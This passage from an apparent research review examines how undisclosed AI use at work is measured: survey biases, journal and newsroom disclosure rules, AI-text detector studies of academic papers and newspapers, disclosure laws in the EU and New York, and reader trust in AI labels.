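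Researchers can also protect people who give an embarrassing answer by having each person secretly flip a coin first. Suppose researchers ask 1,000 lawyers whether they hid AI use from a client this year. Those who flip heads say yes whatever the truth is, and those who flip tails answer honestly. About 500 will say yes because of the coin. If 650 say yes in total, then about 150 of the 500 who flipped tails, or 30%, admitted hiding AI use, but nobody can tell which lawyers they were.

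But an honest lawyer who flips heads has to say that she deceived a client, and she may refuse. The elaborate procedure may also make the question seem more dangerous to her. *The Social Desirability Atlas*, a review of research on this bias, warns that methods meant to reduce it can fail by confusing people or by making the subject seem more sensitive.

The student result can't be used to correct the figures for lawyers or consultants. Students may be punished for using AI, whereas many professionals now work for firms that encourage it, and some may overstate their use. The direction of the bias can also change within one survey. A lawyer whose firm promotes AI might overstate both how much she uses it and how often she tells clients.

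### Who pays for the surveys

Companies that sell software or advice produced most of these figures. Clio and Thomson Reuters sell AI tools for legal work, WalkMe sells software that helps employees use their companies' other software, and KPMG advises companies on AI. Findings that almost every competitor uses AI help to sell AI, and findings that employees misuse it help to sell training and controls. The Law Gazette alerted readers to Clio's commercial interest by attributing its results to "a survey for a legal tech company".

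LexisNexis' *Scaling up* puts AI adoption at 94% among 543 UK legal professionals, close to Clio's 89%. But both companies sell AI to lawyers and may find it easier to reach lawyers who are interested in technology, so the two surveys could be wrong in the same direction.

Clio, a software company that promotes AI, surveyed nearly 3,000 legal professionals in the United States, and 1,202 of them were its own customers, according to Law360's *Small Law AI Use Isn't Translating Into Revenue, Report Says*. Its customers are probably more likely than average to use AI, and perhaps more comfortable telling clients about it.

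The study by Hwang and colleagues has less of this problem, though two of its authors work at IBM Research and the paper recommends an IBM tool for describing AI's contribution to a piece of work. Its main weakness is that its figures for freelancers' intentions come from about a hundred people. The commercial surveys have hundreds or thousands of respondents, but their reports often include less detail about the questions.

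## Academic papers: disclosure rules compared with traces in the text

Researchers can compare what an academic paper's authors declared about their use of AI with signs of AI in the text, so they don't have to rely on survey answers.

### What authors have to declare

Publishers largely agree that an AI can't be an author. According to *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), a post on a computer science blog, most follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journal editors. The committee reasons that an AI tool can't take responsibility for a paper. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which runs many computing conferences, requires every author to be "an identifiable human being" and does not accept collective authors, according to the criteria quoted in *Quick clarification on authorship*. OpenAI's 2026 paper on the Erdős unit distance problem, a famous question in geometry,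 named only the company as author, so ACM could not have published it under those criteria.

Almost all journals let authors use AI, but most require them to disclose it. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge in AI-assisted Academic Writing*, checked the policies of 5,114 highly ranked journals. In January 2025, 3,556 of them required disclosure, 1,529 had no policy, 27 banned AI and two allowed it without disclosure. By October, nearly 800 more required disclosure.

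Publishers generally require authors to disclose AI use that goes beyond language corrections, but offer little guidance on what to write, according to *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox, 2026). For its 2026 annual meeting, the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) let authors revise or translate their own text with AI, and required disclosure only if AI produced new text or helped with the study itself, according to Enago's summary, *American Association for Cancer Research AI Guidelines*. A researcher who has ChatGPT rewrite a clumsy paragraph would not have to disclose it, but one who has it turn five bullet points into a paragraph would, even though the results may look the same to a reader.

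Oxford University Press's *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence* (2026) reports that 74% of researchers surveyed were unclear about when they should disclose AI use. The publisher has since updated its guidelines. Nearly half of journal authors did not acknowledge the extent of their AI use, according to Times Higher Education's *Researchers 'not fully disclosing' AI use, OUP survey reveals* (2026).

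Semafor's *AI-generated papers flood submissions to scientific journals* (2026) reports that arXiv, where scientists post papers before peer review, now bans authors for a year if their papers contain invented references or other obviously AI-generated content. Like the courts' penalties for invented cases, this gives authors a strong reason to check their references but little reason to disclose their use of AI after checking them.

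### How AI writing leaves a trace

Language models overuse certain words, such as "delve", so researchers can look for words that became more common after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Suppose the earlier trend predicted that 1% of abstracts in 2024 would contain a particular word, but 5% did. AI was probably used on at least 4% of abstracts. The true share is likely higher, since many AI-edited abstracts won't contain that word. He and Bu cite a report in *Nature* that about 14% of 1.5 million biomedical abstracts from 2024 contained words typical of AI text.

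He and Bu's main method treats a large set of papers as a mixture of human and AI writing and estimates the proportions. If a word appears in 10% of human sentences, 40% of AI sentences and 16% of a journal's sentences, then AI wrote about a fifth of the journal's sentences, because 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40% = 16%. In practice, the method uses many words and finds the proportions that fit them best.

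Neither method can show that a particular author used AI. Both also become less reliable if authors delete the telltale words, or if people pick up those words from reading AI text.

An AI-text detector, trained on text known to come from people or from language models, can score a single passage. The user sets a threshold, and the detector flags any passage that scores above it as AI-written. A higher threshold wrongly flags fewer human authors but misses more AI text. Fourie (2026), in *AI and the research assistant*, cites work by Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas showing that error rates depend on the threshold and the kind of text. A detector that works well on news articles may therefore do worse on economics papers.

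A good way to measure false positives is to run a detector on papers written before ChatGPT. The AACR did this with a detector from Pangram Labs, as Evanko and Di Natale report in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*. Among manuscripts submitted from 2021 to September 2022, the detector wrongly flagged 0.22% of abstracts (40 of 18,467) and 0.07% of methods sections. This test doesn't measure how much AI text the detector misses. It could also understate today's false positive rate if researchers who read a lot of AI text have begun to write like it.

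### Seventy-six papers out of 75,172

He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found only 76, about 0.1%, whose authors disclosed using AI for writing in the methods or acknowledgements. The share rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% two years later. By then, they estimated AI content at about 40 times the disclosure rate, and they concluded that authors disclosed AI use in one of every 40 papers with statistical evidence of it.

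That ratio is rough because it compares the share of text written by AI, estimated at about 17% (forty times 0.43%), with the share of papers that disclosed using it. If AI wrote half the text of each paper that used it, 34% of papers would have used it, or about 80 for every one that disclosed.

Other problems make the gap look larger than it is. Many journals ask for an AI statement just before the reference list, and a search of methods and acknowledgements could miss it. Some require authors to tell the editor through the submission system or a cover letter, so readers never see the disclosure. He and Bu also couldn't tell polishing from ghostwriting, so some authors who disclosed nothing may not have been required to. But Ahmetoglu and colleagues cite a review that also found a low rate, with AI statements in about 2.5% of more than 2,000 articles on medical education.

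AI writing grew about equally fast in journals with and without AI policies. He and Bu take this as a sign that the policies failed to restrain AI use, but nearly all of the policies permit AI, so there was little reason to expect slower growth. A better test is whether they led to more disclosure. Two thirds of the 76 disclosing papers appeared in journals with a policy, and about 70% of all the journals had one. Unless journals with a policy published an unusually small share of the papers, their authors were no more likely to disclose than authors in other journals. He and Bu did not know when each policy took effect, so some may have been too new to affect the papers they studied.

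### What cancer researchers told their publisher

The AACR requires authors to disclose AI use when they submit a manuscript, so it could compare their disclosures with its detector's results. In 2024 the detector flagged 23% of abstracts (2,749 of 11,959) and 10% of methods sections. At the false positive rate measured on older papers, only about 26 of those abstracts would have been flagged by mistake. Yet *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025) reports that fewer than 25% of authors disclosed their AI use.

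The gap was similar in the first half of 2025. The detector flagged 36% of 7,177 abstracts, and 9% of submissions included a disclosure of AI use. Some of those disclosures were probably in submissions whose abstracts the detector didn't flag, so fewer than one in four of the flagged submissions included one.

That is still far more than the one in 40 that He and Bu found. The AACR's figures cover later papers in a single field, but the way it collected disclosures may also matter, because authors who have to declare AI use before submitting can't forget to mention it. Many freelancers likewise disclose AI use only when a client asks. Even so, most of the flagged authors disclosed nothing. Some may have used AI only for editing or translation, which the detector can't distinguish from text that AI wrote from scratch, and thought that such help didn't count.

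Authors at institutions in English-speaking countries were less than half as likely as other authors to submit text that the detector flagged. Many of the other authors probably used AI to correct or translate their English, the use that journals most often exempt from disclosure.

In late 2023, the AACR also banned peer reviewers from using AI. Evanko and Di Natale report that detections in reviews then fell by more than 50%, although their figures, 46 before and 34 after, amount to a fall of 26%. Detections soon began rising again. Unlike a disclosure rule, the ban was meant to reduce AI use, but it seems to have done so only briefly.

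### Economists disclose the code more than the prose

Fourie's study compares disclosures with a detector's results over a longer period. It covers 56,585 economics working papers (drafts circulated before journal publication) from arXiv and 23 institutions, such as central banks and universities. AI models searched the texts for statements that the authors had used generative AI, and each apparent disclosure got a second check. An audit was too small to show how many statements the search missed.

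| Issued | All papers that disclose AI use | arXiv | Institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2023 | 0.5% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| January–June 2024 | 1.9% | 2.2% | 1.9% |
| January–June 2025 | 6.2% | 7.9% | 5.6% |
| July–December 2025 | 7.2% | 7.0% | 7.4% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4% | 13.2% | 10.3% |
| July–October 2026 | 21.1% | 24.6% | 17.3% |

Fourie then ran a detector trained on economics articles over the introduction and part of the body of each paper. If authors always disclosed AI writing and used AI for nothing else, the flagged papers and the disclosing papers would be nearly the same. In fact they barely overlap. These are the counts for papers since 2023 with both measures:

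| | Flagged by the detector | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Authors disclosed AI use | 137 | 855 |
| No disclosure found | 1,002 | 11,719 |

Only about one in seven papers that disclose AI use is flagged, and about one in eight flagged papers discloses it. If disclosure and flagging were unrelated, about 101 papers would have both, after allowing for differences between series and over time. The actual number, 137, is only modestly higher.

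The main reason is probably the kind of help economists disclose. In about four out of five disclosures that specify a task, AI helped with code, data, literature searches, analysis or derivations. That help may leave no trace in the prose for even a perfect detector to find. Fourie's own disclosure covers both prose and code. Google's Gemini 4 Argon drafted the text, Anthropic's Claude Fable edited it, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra helped with the code.

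Fourie treats a flag as a sign that a paper's prose resembles AI text, not as proof that AI wrote it, so the 1,002 flagged papers without a disclosure can't all be counted as concealment. Some authors may have used AI only for light editing, which many journals don't require them to disclose. The other 11,719 papers can't be assumed free of AI either. If an economist had Claude write all her code but wrote the paper herself, her paper would be counted among them unless she disclosed her use of AI.

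Papers that disclosed AI use also involved more human help. Fourie compared papers by the same economist and found that those with a disclosure named 0.55 more research assistants in their acknowledgements, against an average of 0.83 for papers without one, and were about five pages longer. Fourie's explanation is that AI makes coding and data work cheaper, so economists take on bigger projects that still need assistants. Another possibility is that careful record-keepers both thank everyone and mention every tool, but papers that disclosed AI only for writing named no more assistants than usual, which is evidence against this. That group had only 68 papers, and most of the evidence comes from a few of the 24 series. The detector's flag was not consistently linked to the number of assistants or to length, so disclosure and AI-like prose seem to identify different kinds of papers.

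### Sharing the blame with co-authors

When a solo author discloses AI use, readers know who used it, but when four authors write "we used AI", readers can't tell which of them did. Fourie proposes a model in which this ambiguity makes teams more willing to disclose.

Suppose a team of n authors has used AI. Let b be the personal cost to each author of staying silent, for example because it feels dishonest or breaks a journal's rule. Let s be the reputation an author would lose if readers were certain that he or she had used the AI. Finally, let r be the chance, in readers' minds, that a paper without a disclosure used AI anyway. Disclosure pays for each author when

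b > (s/n)(1 − r).

Suppose s is 100 points, b is 30, and readers suspect AI use in 20% of papers with no disclosure. By disclosing, a solo author loses 80 points, each of two authors loses 40, and each of four authors loses 20. Only the team of four discloses, because only its loss per author is below b. If readers suspect 80% of papers with no disclosure, the solo author also discloses, because she would probably have been suspected anyway and loses only 20 points by admitting it.

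In this model, authors who disclose AI use admit something that readers hold against them, which makes those who stay silent look better. Disclosure therefore doesn't spread until everyone discloses, as it does in Grossman's model. If half of all papers use AI and nobody discloses it, readers should suspect half of the papers without a disclosure. Once half of the users disclose, readers should suspect only a third of the papers without one.

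The data give the model little support. It predicts more disclosure from larger teams, but solo authors disclosed most often.

| Number of authors | Papers that disclose AI use |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2% |
| 2 | 5.3% |
| 3 | 5.4% |
| 4 | 6.5% |
| 5 or more | 8.5% |

This difference disappeared when Fourie compared papers by the same economist, but there was still no clear sign that larger teams disclose more. The tests of related explanations that the data allowed were also inconclusive.

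This does not rule out shared blame, because the model assumes that teams of every size are equally likely to use AI. Solo authors have nobody to share the coding with, so they may use AI more. Among solo papers, 10.5% of those that named no research assistant disclosed AI use, compared with 6.1% of those that named one. Higher AI use among solo authors could hide a greater willingness to disclose among teams. Fourie suggests an experiment that keeps the AI-assisted task the same and varies only whether the statement names the person who used the AI.

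### Why mathematicians started disclosing

The share of new mathematics papers on arXiv that acknowledged AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, when 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution. These figures come from Abrishami's short analysis for Epoch AI, *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use, up from 4% in April*.

De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, found a higher share when he checked by hand all 152 new arXiv papers in two areas of mathematics over five days in September. Of these, 61 (40%) disclosed AI use, 53 for the mathematics itself and eight for language, typesetting or figures. Another six stated that the authors had not used AI, and 85 had no statement.

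In April, mathematicians seem to have disclosed AI use less often than economists, and by the autumn they did so more often. Part of the reason may be that other mathematicians can check a proof line by line, so learning that AI found it gives them less reason to doubt the result than it would in economics, where readers often have to trust data work they haven't seen. But proofs were just as checkable in April, and lasting differences between the fields can't fully explain such a quick change.

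AI got better at mathematics during 2026, so mathematicians had more AI use to disclose. Disclosing it probably also became less embarrassing, because using a tool that solves problems that had defeated experts for decades no longer suggests that the author couldn't do routine work. Readers may also suspect AI use in any new paper, which in Fourie's model makes admitting it less damaging.

Mathematicians also began to press one another to disclose their use of AI. For every paper he read, De Bie emailed the authors and asked them to add a statement, even if they had not used AI. He received 33 replies, and several authors promised to add a statement in their next revision. Apparently they had not disclosed earlier because nobody had asked. De Bie reports that before 2027 the publisher Springer plans to start requiring an AI statement with every new submission, so mathematicians who plan to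 publish there may as well write one now.

Mathematicians still have a reason to hide their use of AI, because they may lose credit if they disclose it. In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Guo (2026) proposes that evaluators subtract every part of a paper that standard AI tools could reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. Hiding AI use would gain an author nothing if evaluators could apply this rule perfectly, but they can't test every step, and an author who lists what the AI did shows them which parts to subtract.

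Counting disclosures can't show how much AI use mathematicians still hide. A third of papers report using AI for the mathematics, and De Bie thinks the true share is probably higher. An AI-text detector would be little help in checking this, because an author can write up an AI's proof in her own words.

### Should journals make disclosure compulsory?

Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, argue that disclosure should be mandatory, standardised and verifiable. Disclosure burdens the author but benefits everyone who relies on research, so too few authors will disclose voluntarily. Universities also hire partly on past papers, and a committee that can't tell the applicant's work from AI's may choose someone who is good with AI over someone who is good at research.

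Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, says journals and conferences urgently need to require detailed statements of AI use to protect the integrity of mathematics. In the statement that opens his own essay, he says he used a GPT model to find examples and legal precedents, recall words and help with the bibliography, but wrote all the text himself. A reader learns much more from this than from "AI tools assisted the author".

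The main objection to disclosure rules is that they punish honest authors. Castellacci and colleagues cite a finding that people rate a manuscript 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale when they know AI helped with it. Suppose four authors submit equally good papers to a journal that requires disclosure, and all four used AI, but only one admits it. She would lose 0.32 points for following the rule, while the other three would lose nothing. If disclosure were voluntary, she would lose as much by disclosing, but she could stay silent without breaking a rule.

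Loi (2026), in *The Journal of Prompt Engineered (Moral) Philosophy*, expects authors to hide their use of AI most in their most important work. A disclosure is permanent, so it does the author more harm on a paper that could make their career. Authors can play down AI's role without lying, by forgetting how much it helped with early ideas, comparing themselves with someone who let it write everything, or choosing a vague phrase such as "AI tools were consulted during drafting". Loi bases the prediction on authors' incentives and has no data for it. Fourie's results don't obviously support it, since the papers with disclosures were longer and had more assistants. But a long paper isn't necessarily important, and bigger projects may use AI more.

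To protect honest authors, journals would have to catch those who hide their AI use, and detectors can only partly help. They would mostly catch AI prose, which is more common among authors outside English-speaking countries, and miss AI-written code and AI-found proofs. An author who had a chatbot correct her English would therefore be more likely to face questions than one who had it run the whole analysis. Even a false positive rate of 0.22% would wrongly flag about 26 of 12,000 human-written submissions.

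Clearer questions from journals could help even without a detector. Glynn, a critic of He and Bu's conclusions, says in Bradford's article for *The Scientist* that publishers should stop exempting "light editing" because nobody knows where it ends. De Bie recommends that authors state when they haven't used AI, which would make a missing statement noticeable. If a journal required an answer from everyone, authors who wanted to hide AI use would have to lie.

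Ahmetoglu and colleagues tested a form in which authors record what AI did at each stage. The form then drafts their disclosure statement. The 31 researchers who tried it produced longer and more complete statements than they had written unaided, and were no less comfortable with disclosing. But they had volunteered for a study about disclosure, so the result is weak evidence about authors who would rather hide their AI use.

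A disclosure form filled in at submission also depends on memory, and people often misremember which ideas came from an AI. Trattner (2026), in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, proposes that researchers keep a short record, as they work, of the choices AI influenced, such as what to study. Other researchers could use the record to check those choices, which they can't do with a statement that merely names ChatGPT.

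## News articles: disclosure rules compared with traces in the text

Academic journals write disclosure rules for outside authors, but newspapers write them mostly for their own staff. A newspaper can usually decide how much to tell readers about its use of AI, and it may lose subscribers by telling them.

### Where newsrooms draw the line

Newsroom policies differ mainly in how much AI must contribute to a story before the newsroom tells readers. Fortune adds notes to stories saying that its journalists used AI as a research tool. The trade publisher Arizent promises in its *Responsible AI Use Policy* to "always disclose when AI contributes directly to anything we publish". A chatbot that only helped a reporter find sources may not have contributed "directly", so Fortune's notes may cover AI use that Arizent's promise leaves out. The religion news site FāVS News has a higher threshold for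 disclosure. Its *AI policy* says it explains how and why it used AI if AI played "a major role" in a story.

Suppose a reporter has AI summarise a long court file and suggest an opening paragraph, then writes the rest herself. Fortune might mention that she used AI for research. Arizent would presumably disclose the AI-written paragraph if she kept it, and FāVS News could reasonably say nothing. So unless readers know the outlet's policy, they can't take the absence of a note to mean that AI played no part.

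Any of these policies can fail if the reporter doesn't tell her editor how she used AI, because editors can disclose only what they know. CFE Media's *AI Policy Statement* acknowledges that it can be "difficult or impossible" to find out all the ways a reporter has used AI, and makes each reporter accountable for the accuracy and originality of her work.

### Europe exempts text that an editor has reviewed

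Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires anyone who publishes AI-generated text on matters of public interest to disclose that AI generated it, as the law firm Cobalt explains. This duty took effect on 2 August 2026. A 2026 amendment postponed most of the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, but Ropes & Gray's *You talkin to me* describes Article 50 as largely untouched. The amendment did give companies until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to the output of AI systems already on the market. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms that the other transparency duties were not delayed.

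Most newspapers will rarely need a label, however, because Article 50 exempts text that a human has reviewed if a person or company takes editorial responsibility for it. Newspapers normally take that responsibility for everything they publish, so they only need to have a human review the text.

Suppose Claude writes an article about a city budget. The newspaper has to label the article if it publishes it automatically, but not if an editor first spends ten minutes reviewing it, at a cost of €10. A newspaper that expects the label to cost it more than €10 in lost readers will pay for the review and omit the label. The exemption therefore encourages newspapers to check AI text but not to tell readers about it. California has a similar exemption for AI messages to patients that a doctor has reviewed. How much the newspaper exemption protects readers depends on how thorough a review has to be.

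AI companies' duty to mark their output may make it riskier for publishers to hide their use of AI. If the marks survive publication, readers or rival newspapers could detect AI text even when the publisher did not have to label it. But editing or retyping the text may remove the marks.

### New York's bill

New York could become the first US state to regulate how newsrooms use AI. Its legislature passed the FAIR News Act with bipartisan support in June 2026, according to TheWrap's *New York Passes Legislation Requiring AI Disclosures in News Content*. Governor Kathy Hochul had still not decided on the bill on 1 October, according to R Street Institute's *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom* (2026), an op-ed that opposes it. MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* reports that she has until the end of the year to decide on the AI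 bills passed in 2026.

In November Hochul vetoed a different bill, which would have required AI systems to warn users that their answers may be wrong. Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, reports that she thought it might violate free-speech protections, partly because it covered artistic content that isn't meant to be factual. That objection is weaker against the news bill, but that bill's opponents also say it violates freedom of the press.

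The text published by the New York State Senate requires a conspicuous label at the top of any news content "substantially" created by generative AI, or a spoken notice at the start of audio. The fine is $1,000 for a first offence and $5,000 after that. But content needs no label if it is eligible for copyright registration, which in the United States requires a human author.

This exemption is probably narrower than the European one. An editor who approves an AI article unchanged has reviewed it but is hardly its author. A reporter who rewrites much of an AI draft might qualify. R Street objects that newsrooms would have to decide an unsettled copyright question for every article, and predicts that they would label everything or give up AI. Newsrooms could also assume that their edits were enough and publish without a label. If a label would cost a small news site $50 in revenue from lost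 readers, the site saves money on average by omitting it when the chance of a $1,000 fine is below 5%.

The New York State Broadcasters Association complains that a local station could be liable for a national news service's story even if the station didn't know that AI had created it. The K&L Gates lawyers were in a similar position when they filed a brief based on another firm's AI research. A station could protect itself by asking its suppliers whether they used AI, though it would have to rely on their answers.

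Unions supported the bill, which the president of The NewsGuild of New York called "an important first step" in the union's *Statement on the passage of the NY FAIR News Act* (2026). The first version would have done more for journalists. New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A8962B* (2025) shows that lawmakers dropped its sections on disclosing AI use to news workers, oversight of AI systems and workplace protections. Journalists who want those protections will have to seek them elsewhere, for example in union contracts.

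Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Journalist Accuses Ohio's Main Newspaper*, reports that a journalist accused Cleveland.com of publishing an AI article under her name without her knowledge while she was on her honeymoon. If she is right, the newsroom hid its use of AI from her as well as from readers.

### AI text in American newspapers

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study to compare traces of AI in news articles with disclosure of its use. It covers 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between mid-June and mid-September 2025. The researchers ran the articles through a detector from Pangram Labs, whose software the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) also used on its manuscripts. The detector classified 5.2% as AI-generated and 3.9% as a mixture of human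 and AI text, or 9.1% in all.

| Articles | AI use detected |
|---|---|
| All | 9.1% |
| Newspapers with a print circulation above 100,000 | 1.7% |
| Newspapers with a smaller circulation | 9.3% |
| Weather | 27.7% |
| Science and technology | 16.1% |
| Health | 11.7% |
| Crime, law and justice | 5.2% |
| Conflict and war | 4.3% |
| In English | 8.0% |
| In other languages | 31.0% |

The difference between large and small newspapers is smaller when each newspaper counts equally, with rates of 5.0% for large newspapers and 8.5% for small ones. The large newspapers that supplied the most articles must therefore have used less AI than other large ones. AI use also varied by owner. The detector flagged over 15% of articles at the chains Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media, but under 1% at Hearst. Advance Publications, which owns Cleveland.com, used AI in 81% of its weather reports.

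Few of these flags are likely to be false if the detector works as well on local news as on older opinion pieces. It flagged five of 5,029 opinion articles from before December 2022, or 0.1%. At that error rate across all the news articles tested, about 190 of the 17,059 flags would be mistakes. But when Russell and colleagues ran a rival detector on 500 articles that Pangram's had classified as AI-generated, it classified 108 of them as human-written. Pangram Labs employees co-wrote the study, so an independent check would be useful.

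Russell and colleagues then read 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that only seven (3.5%) disclosed any use of AI. By comparison, nearly a quarter of the AACR's authors disclosed theirs. The AACR asks every author about AI at submission, but 186 of the 200 newspapers had no public AI policy. Of the rest, 12 allowed AI and two banned it. Large outlets such as Reuters and the Guardian, however, had released AI guidelines by the summer of 2023, according to the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *New York’s FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists*.

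The study's summary states that 94% of publishers "did not disclose AI use", but this figure is the share of newspapers without a public policy that allows AI. It includes the two newspapers that ban AI, and it doesn't count missing labels.

Some of the 193 articles without a disclosure may have involved only light editing, which many readers might not mind. The detector also misses a lot of AI use. R Street cites a 2023 survey in which about 70% of journalists said their organisations used generative AI for tasks such as transcribing interviews, drafting headlines and translating. AI transcription leaves no trace in a story that a reporter writes herself. Sources use AI as well. Russell and colleagues found an article that appeared human-written except for a quotation, which the source had probably written with AI.

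At the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, an AI detector flagged 4.6% of opinion pieces in the summer of 2025 but only 0.7% of other articles. Most people who wrote flagged opinion pieces were occasional contributors, not full-time journalists. AI use was highest among politicians, executives and scientists, while veteran columnists had almost no flagged articles. Editors know less about how guests work than about how colleagues do, so guests can hide AI use more easily. False flags make up a larger share of all flags when fewer articles are flagged. If the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of human-written articles, about one in seven of the flagged non-opinion articles could be a mistake.

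Undisclosed AI text also contained more errors. Russell and colleagues checked 100 articles classified as AI-generated and 100 classified as human-written. They found false or unsupported claims, such as invented quotations, in 41 of the AI articles and 5 of the human ones. AI may not be the only cause, because newsrooms that rely on it may have fewer people to check facts. But if editors reviewed the AI articles before publication, they missed many errors, so Europe's exemption for reviewed text may not protect readers unless the reviews are thorough.

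AI can also produce stories faster than anyone can check them properly. *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter* (Waugh, October 2026) reported that a single writer who appeared to use AI heavily was producing more than 50 stories a day for the business site Quartz. In an eight-hour day, that leaves less than ten minutes to write and check each story.

### A columnist who did not exist

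In 2026 the Mississippi Free Press, a non-profit news outlet, admitted that it had published an AI-written column under the name of an author who did not exist. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026) includes the case in a running list of AI scandals in the news. Whoever submitted the column hid from the editors that AI had written it and who was being paid for it. The editors believed it was the work of a real person and presented it to readers that way.

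The outlet said it had suspected nothing until the supposed author sent an invoice under a different name. Wired had also caught a purported freelancer called Margaux Blanchard in 2025 through payment details rather than the article itself. This can't happen with a contributor who uses her own name or doesn't ask for money, so such cases probably reveal only a small part of the AI writing that outsiders submit.

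Real writers have also had articles removed for using AI. The Australian news site Crikey took down a series because its author had used ChatGPT for editing, which the site's strict policy forbade. FāVS News might not have considered the same use worth mentioning.

Suspicion can also fall on writers who deny using AI. In late November 2026, readers ran a guest essay in the New York Times through Pangram's detector, which classified over 70% of it as AI text. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Did the New York Times Just Accidentally Publish an AI-Generated Article?*, got the same result. She also tested several of the essayist's other recent articles, and most scored above 90%. The essayist, a psychotherapist, said that he hadn't used AI for any of them and knew that the Times bars contributors from using generative AI. He added that the essay had gone through several rounds of revision with the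 newspaper's editors.

Even with its low error rate, the detector could repeatedly flag a writer whose own style resembles AI writing. Several false flags in a row would be extremely unlikely if the errors were independent, but these would share a cause. Drafts and notes might support the writer's denial, but they couldn't prove it.

### What readers want and how they react

In a Pew survey that Russell and colleagues cite, 76% of Americans considered it important to know whether AI had generated what they were reading. In another, 56% said they would have less confidence in a news article if they knew that AI had written it. These answers are consistent, because readers may want a label so that they can be more careful with the article. But a newspaper that discloses its use of AI can expect some readers to trust it less.

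Experiments confirm the loss of trust. In one that Prajod cites, people considered headlines labelled "AI-generated" less accurate and were less willing to share them, even when the headlines were true or a human had written them. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) describes an experiment in which people saw an article about universal basic income with or without an AI label. The label made the article seem less accurate but had little other effect.

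Better labels might reduce the loss of trust. *More Human or More AI?* (2026) attributes readers' reaction to headlines partly to their assumption that no human was involved. If that is right, a newspaper could regain some trust by saying that an editor checked the text. Prajod also cites a study in which readers trusted AI-labelled articles less, even though they rated them as accurate and fair. Listing the articles' sources reduced this effect.

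Prajod's own experiment is less encouraging. Its detailed labels said that a human had reviewed the article, listed what AI had done and gave an address for reporting errors. Trust in lifestyle articles fell from 9.9 to 9.2 on a 15-point scale, while trust in political articles hardly changed. Participants chose to subscribe after 50% of sessions without labels, 44% of those with one-line labels and 28% of those with detailed ones. Yet 22 of the 34 participants included in the analysis said they preferred the detailed labels.

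With so few people, the difference in subscriptions between the two kinds of label could be due to chance. Everyone also read the unlabelled articles first, so some may have lost interest by the time they saw a label. Because the detailed label added several things at once, the experiment can't show whether the statement about human review helped or hurt. It does suggest that such a statement doesn't make up for a long description of what AI did.

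The one-line labels reduced trust only slightly, but they left readers to guess what the AI had done. *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?* (Prajod, 2026) proposes a compromise in which readers can open a short label for details of how AI contributed. Most readers would probably never open the details, since six of the original 40 participants missed or didn't read at least one label even though they had been told to read it.

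Participants also suggested labels for articles written without AI. If newspapers used such labels consistently, readers could draw conclusions from a missing one, as De Bie hopes they will with mathematics papers. But a newspaper depends on its writers to tell it whether they used AI, so the editors of the Mississippi Free Press could in good faith have put a "no AI" label on the work of a columnist who turned out to be invented.

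## Measuring AI's real role when many users stay silent

Many figures on AI use at work depend on reports from people who don't know AI was used or would rather not say. The editors of the Mississippi Free Press, for example, couldn't have reported an AI-written column they had published, because they didn't know AI had written it. Payments, chat logs and the text itself can reveal AI use without anyone admitting it, but they miss a lot of it for other reasons.

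### How many people use AI at work?

Estimates of AI use in the United States range from about a quarter to more than three quarters, depending on what researchers count. Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks, and Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* charts the answers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) weights such answers by each firm's number of employees. The Bureau also surveyed workers in March, according to Route Fifty's *AI is already on the job, and Census is keeping count* (2026). *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, adds one survey of workers and another of executives. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes an index based on company spending recorded by the payments firm Ramp.

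| Source | What it counts | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kent Applied, on Census data | Firms that used AI in the past two weeks | September–October 2026 | 24.6% |
| *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* | Workers whose firm reported using AI | November 2025–January 2026 | 32% |
| Allen, on a worker survey | Workers who used generative AI for work | November 2025 | 41% |
| Allen, on an executive survey | Workers whose firm uses AI, according to its executives | November 2025 | 78% |
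| Route Fifty, on Census data | Workers who used AI for at least one of 11 work tasks | March 2026 | About 55% |
| FRED Blog, on Ramp data | Firms that paid for AI | September 2026 | More than half |

Much of the variation arises because most firms are small but most people work for large ones. Suppose nine firms have two employees each, a tenth has 82, and only the tenth uses AI. Then 10% of firms use AI, but 82% of workers have an employer that does. Large firms do report more AI use. Willison (2026) calculates in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* that reported use recently averaged 40.7% among firms with at least 250 employees and 23.3% among those with one to four.

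The table seems to show some hidden use. Around the end of 2025, 41% of workers said they used AI for work, but only 32% worked for a firm that reported using it. Even if everybody at those firms used AI, another 9% of workers must have used it somewhere that didn't report it. But the two surveys cover different periods. Only 35% of workers had used AI in the previous week, which is much closer to 32%, and some of them were probably self-employed.

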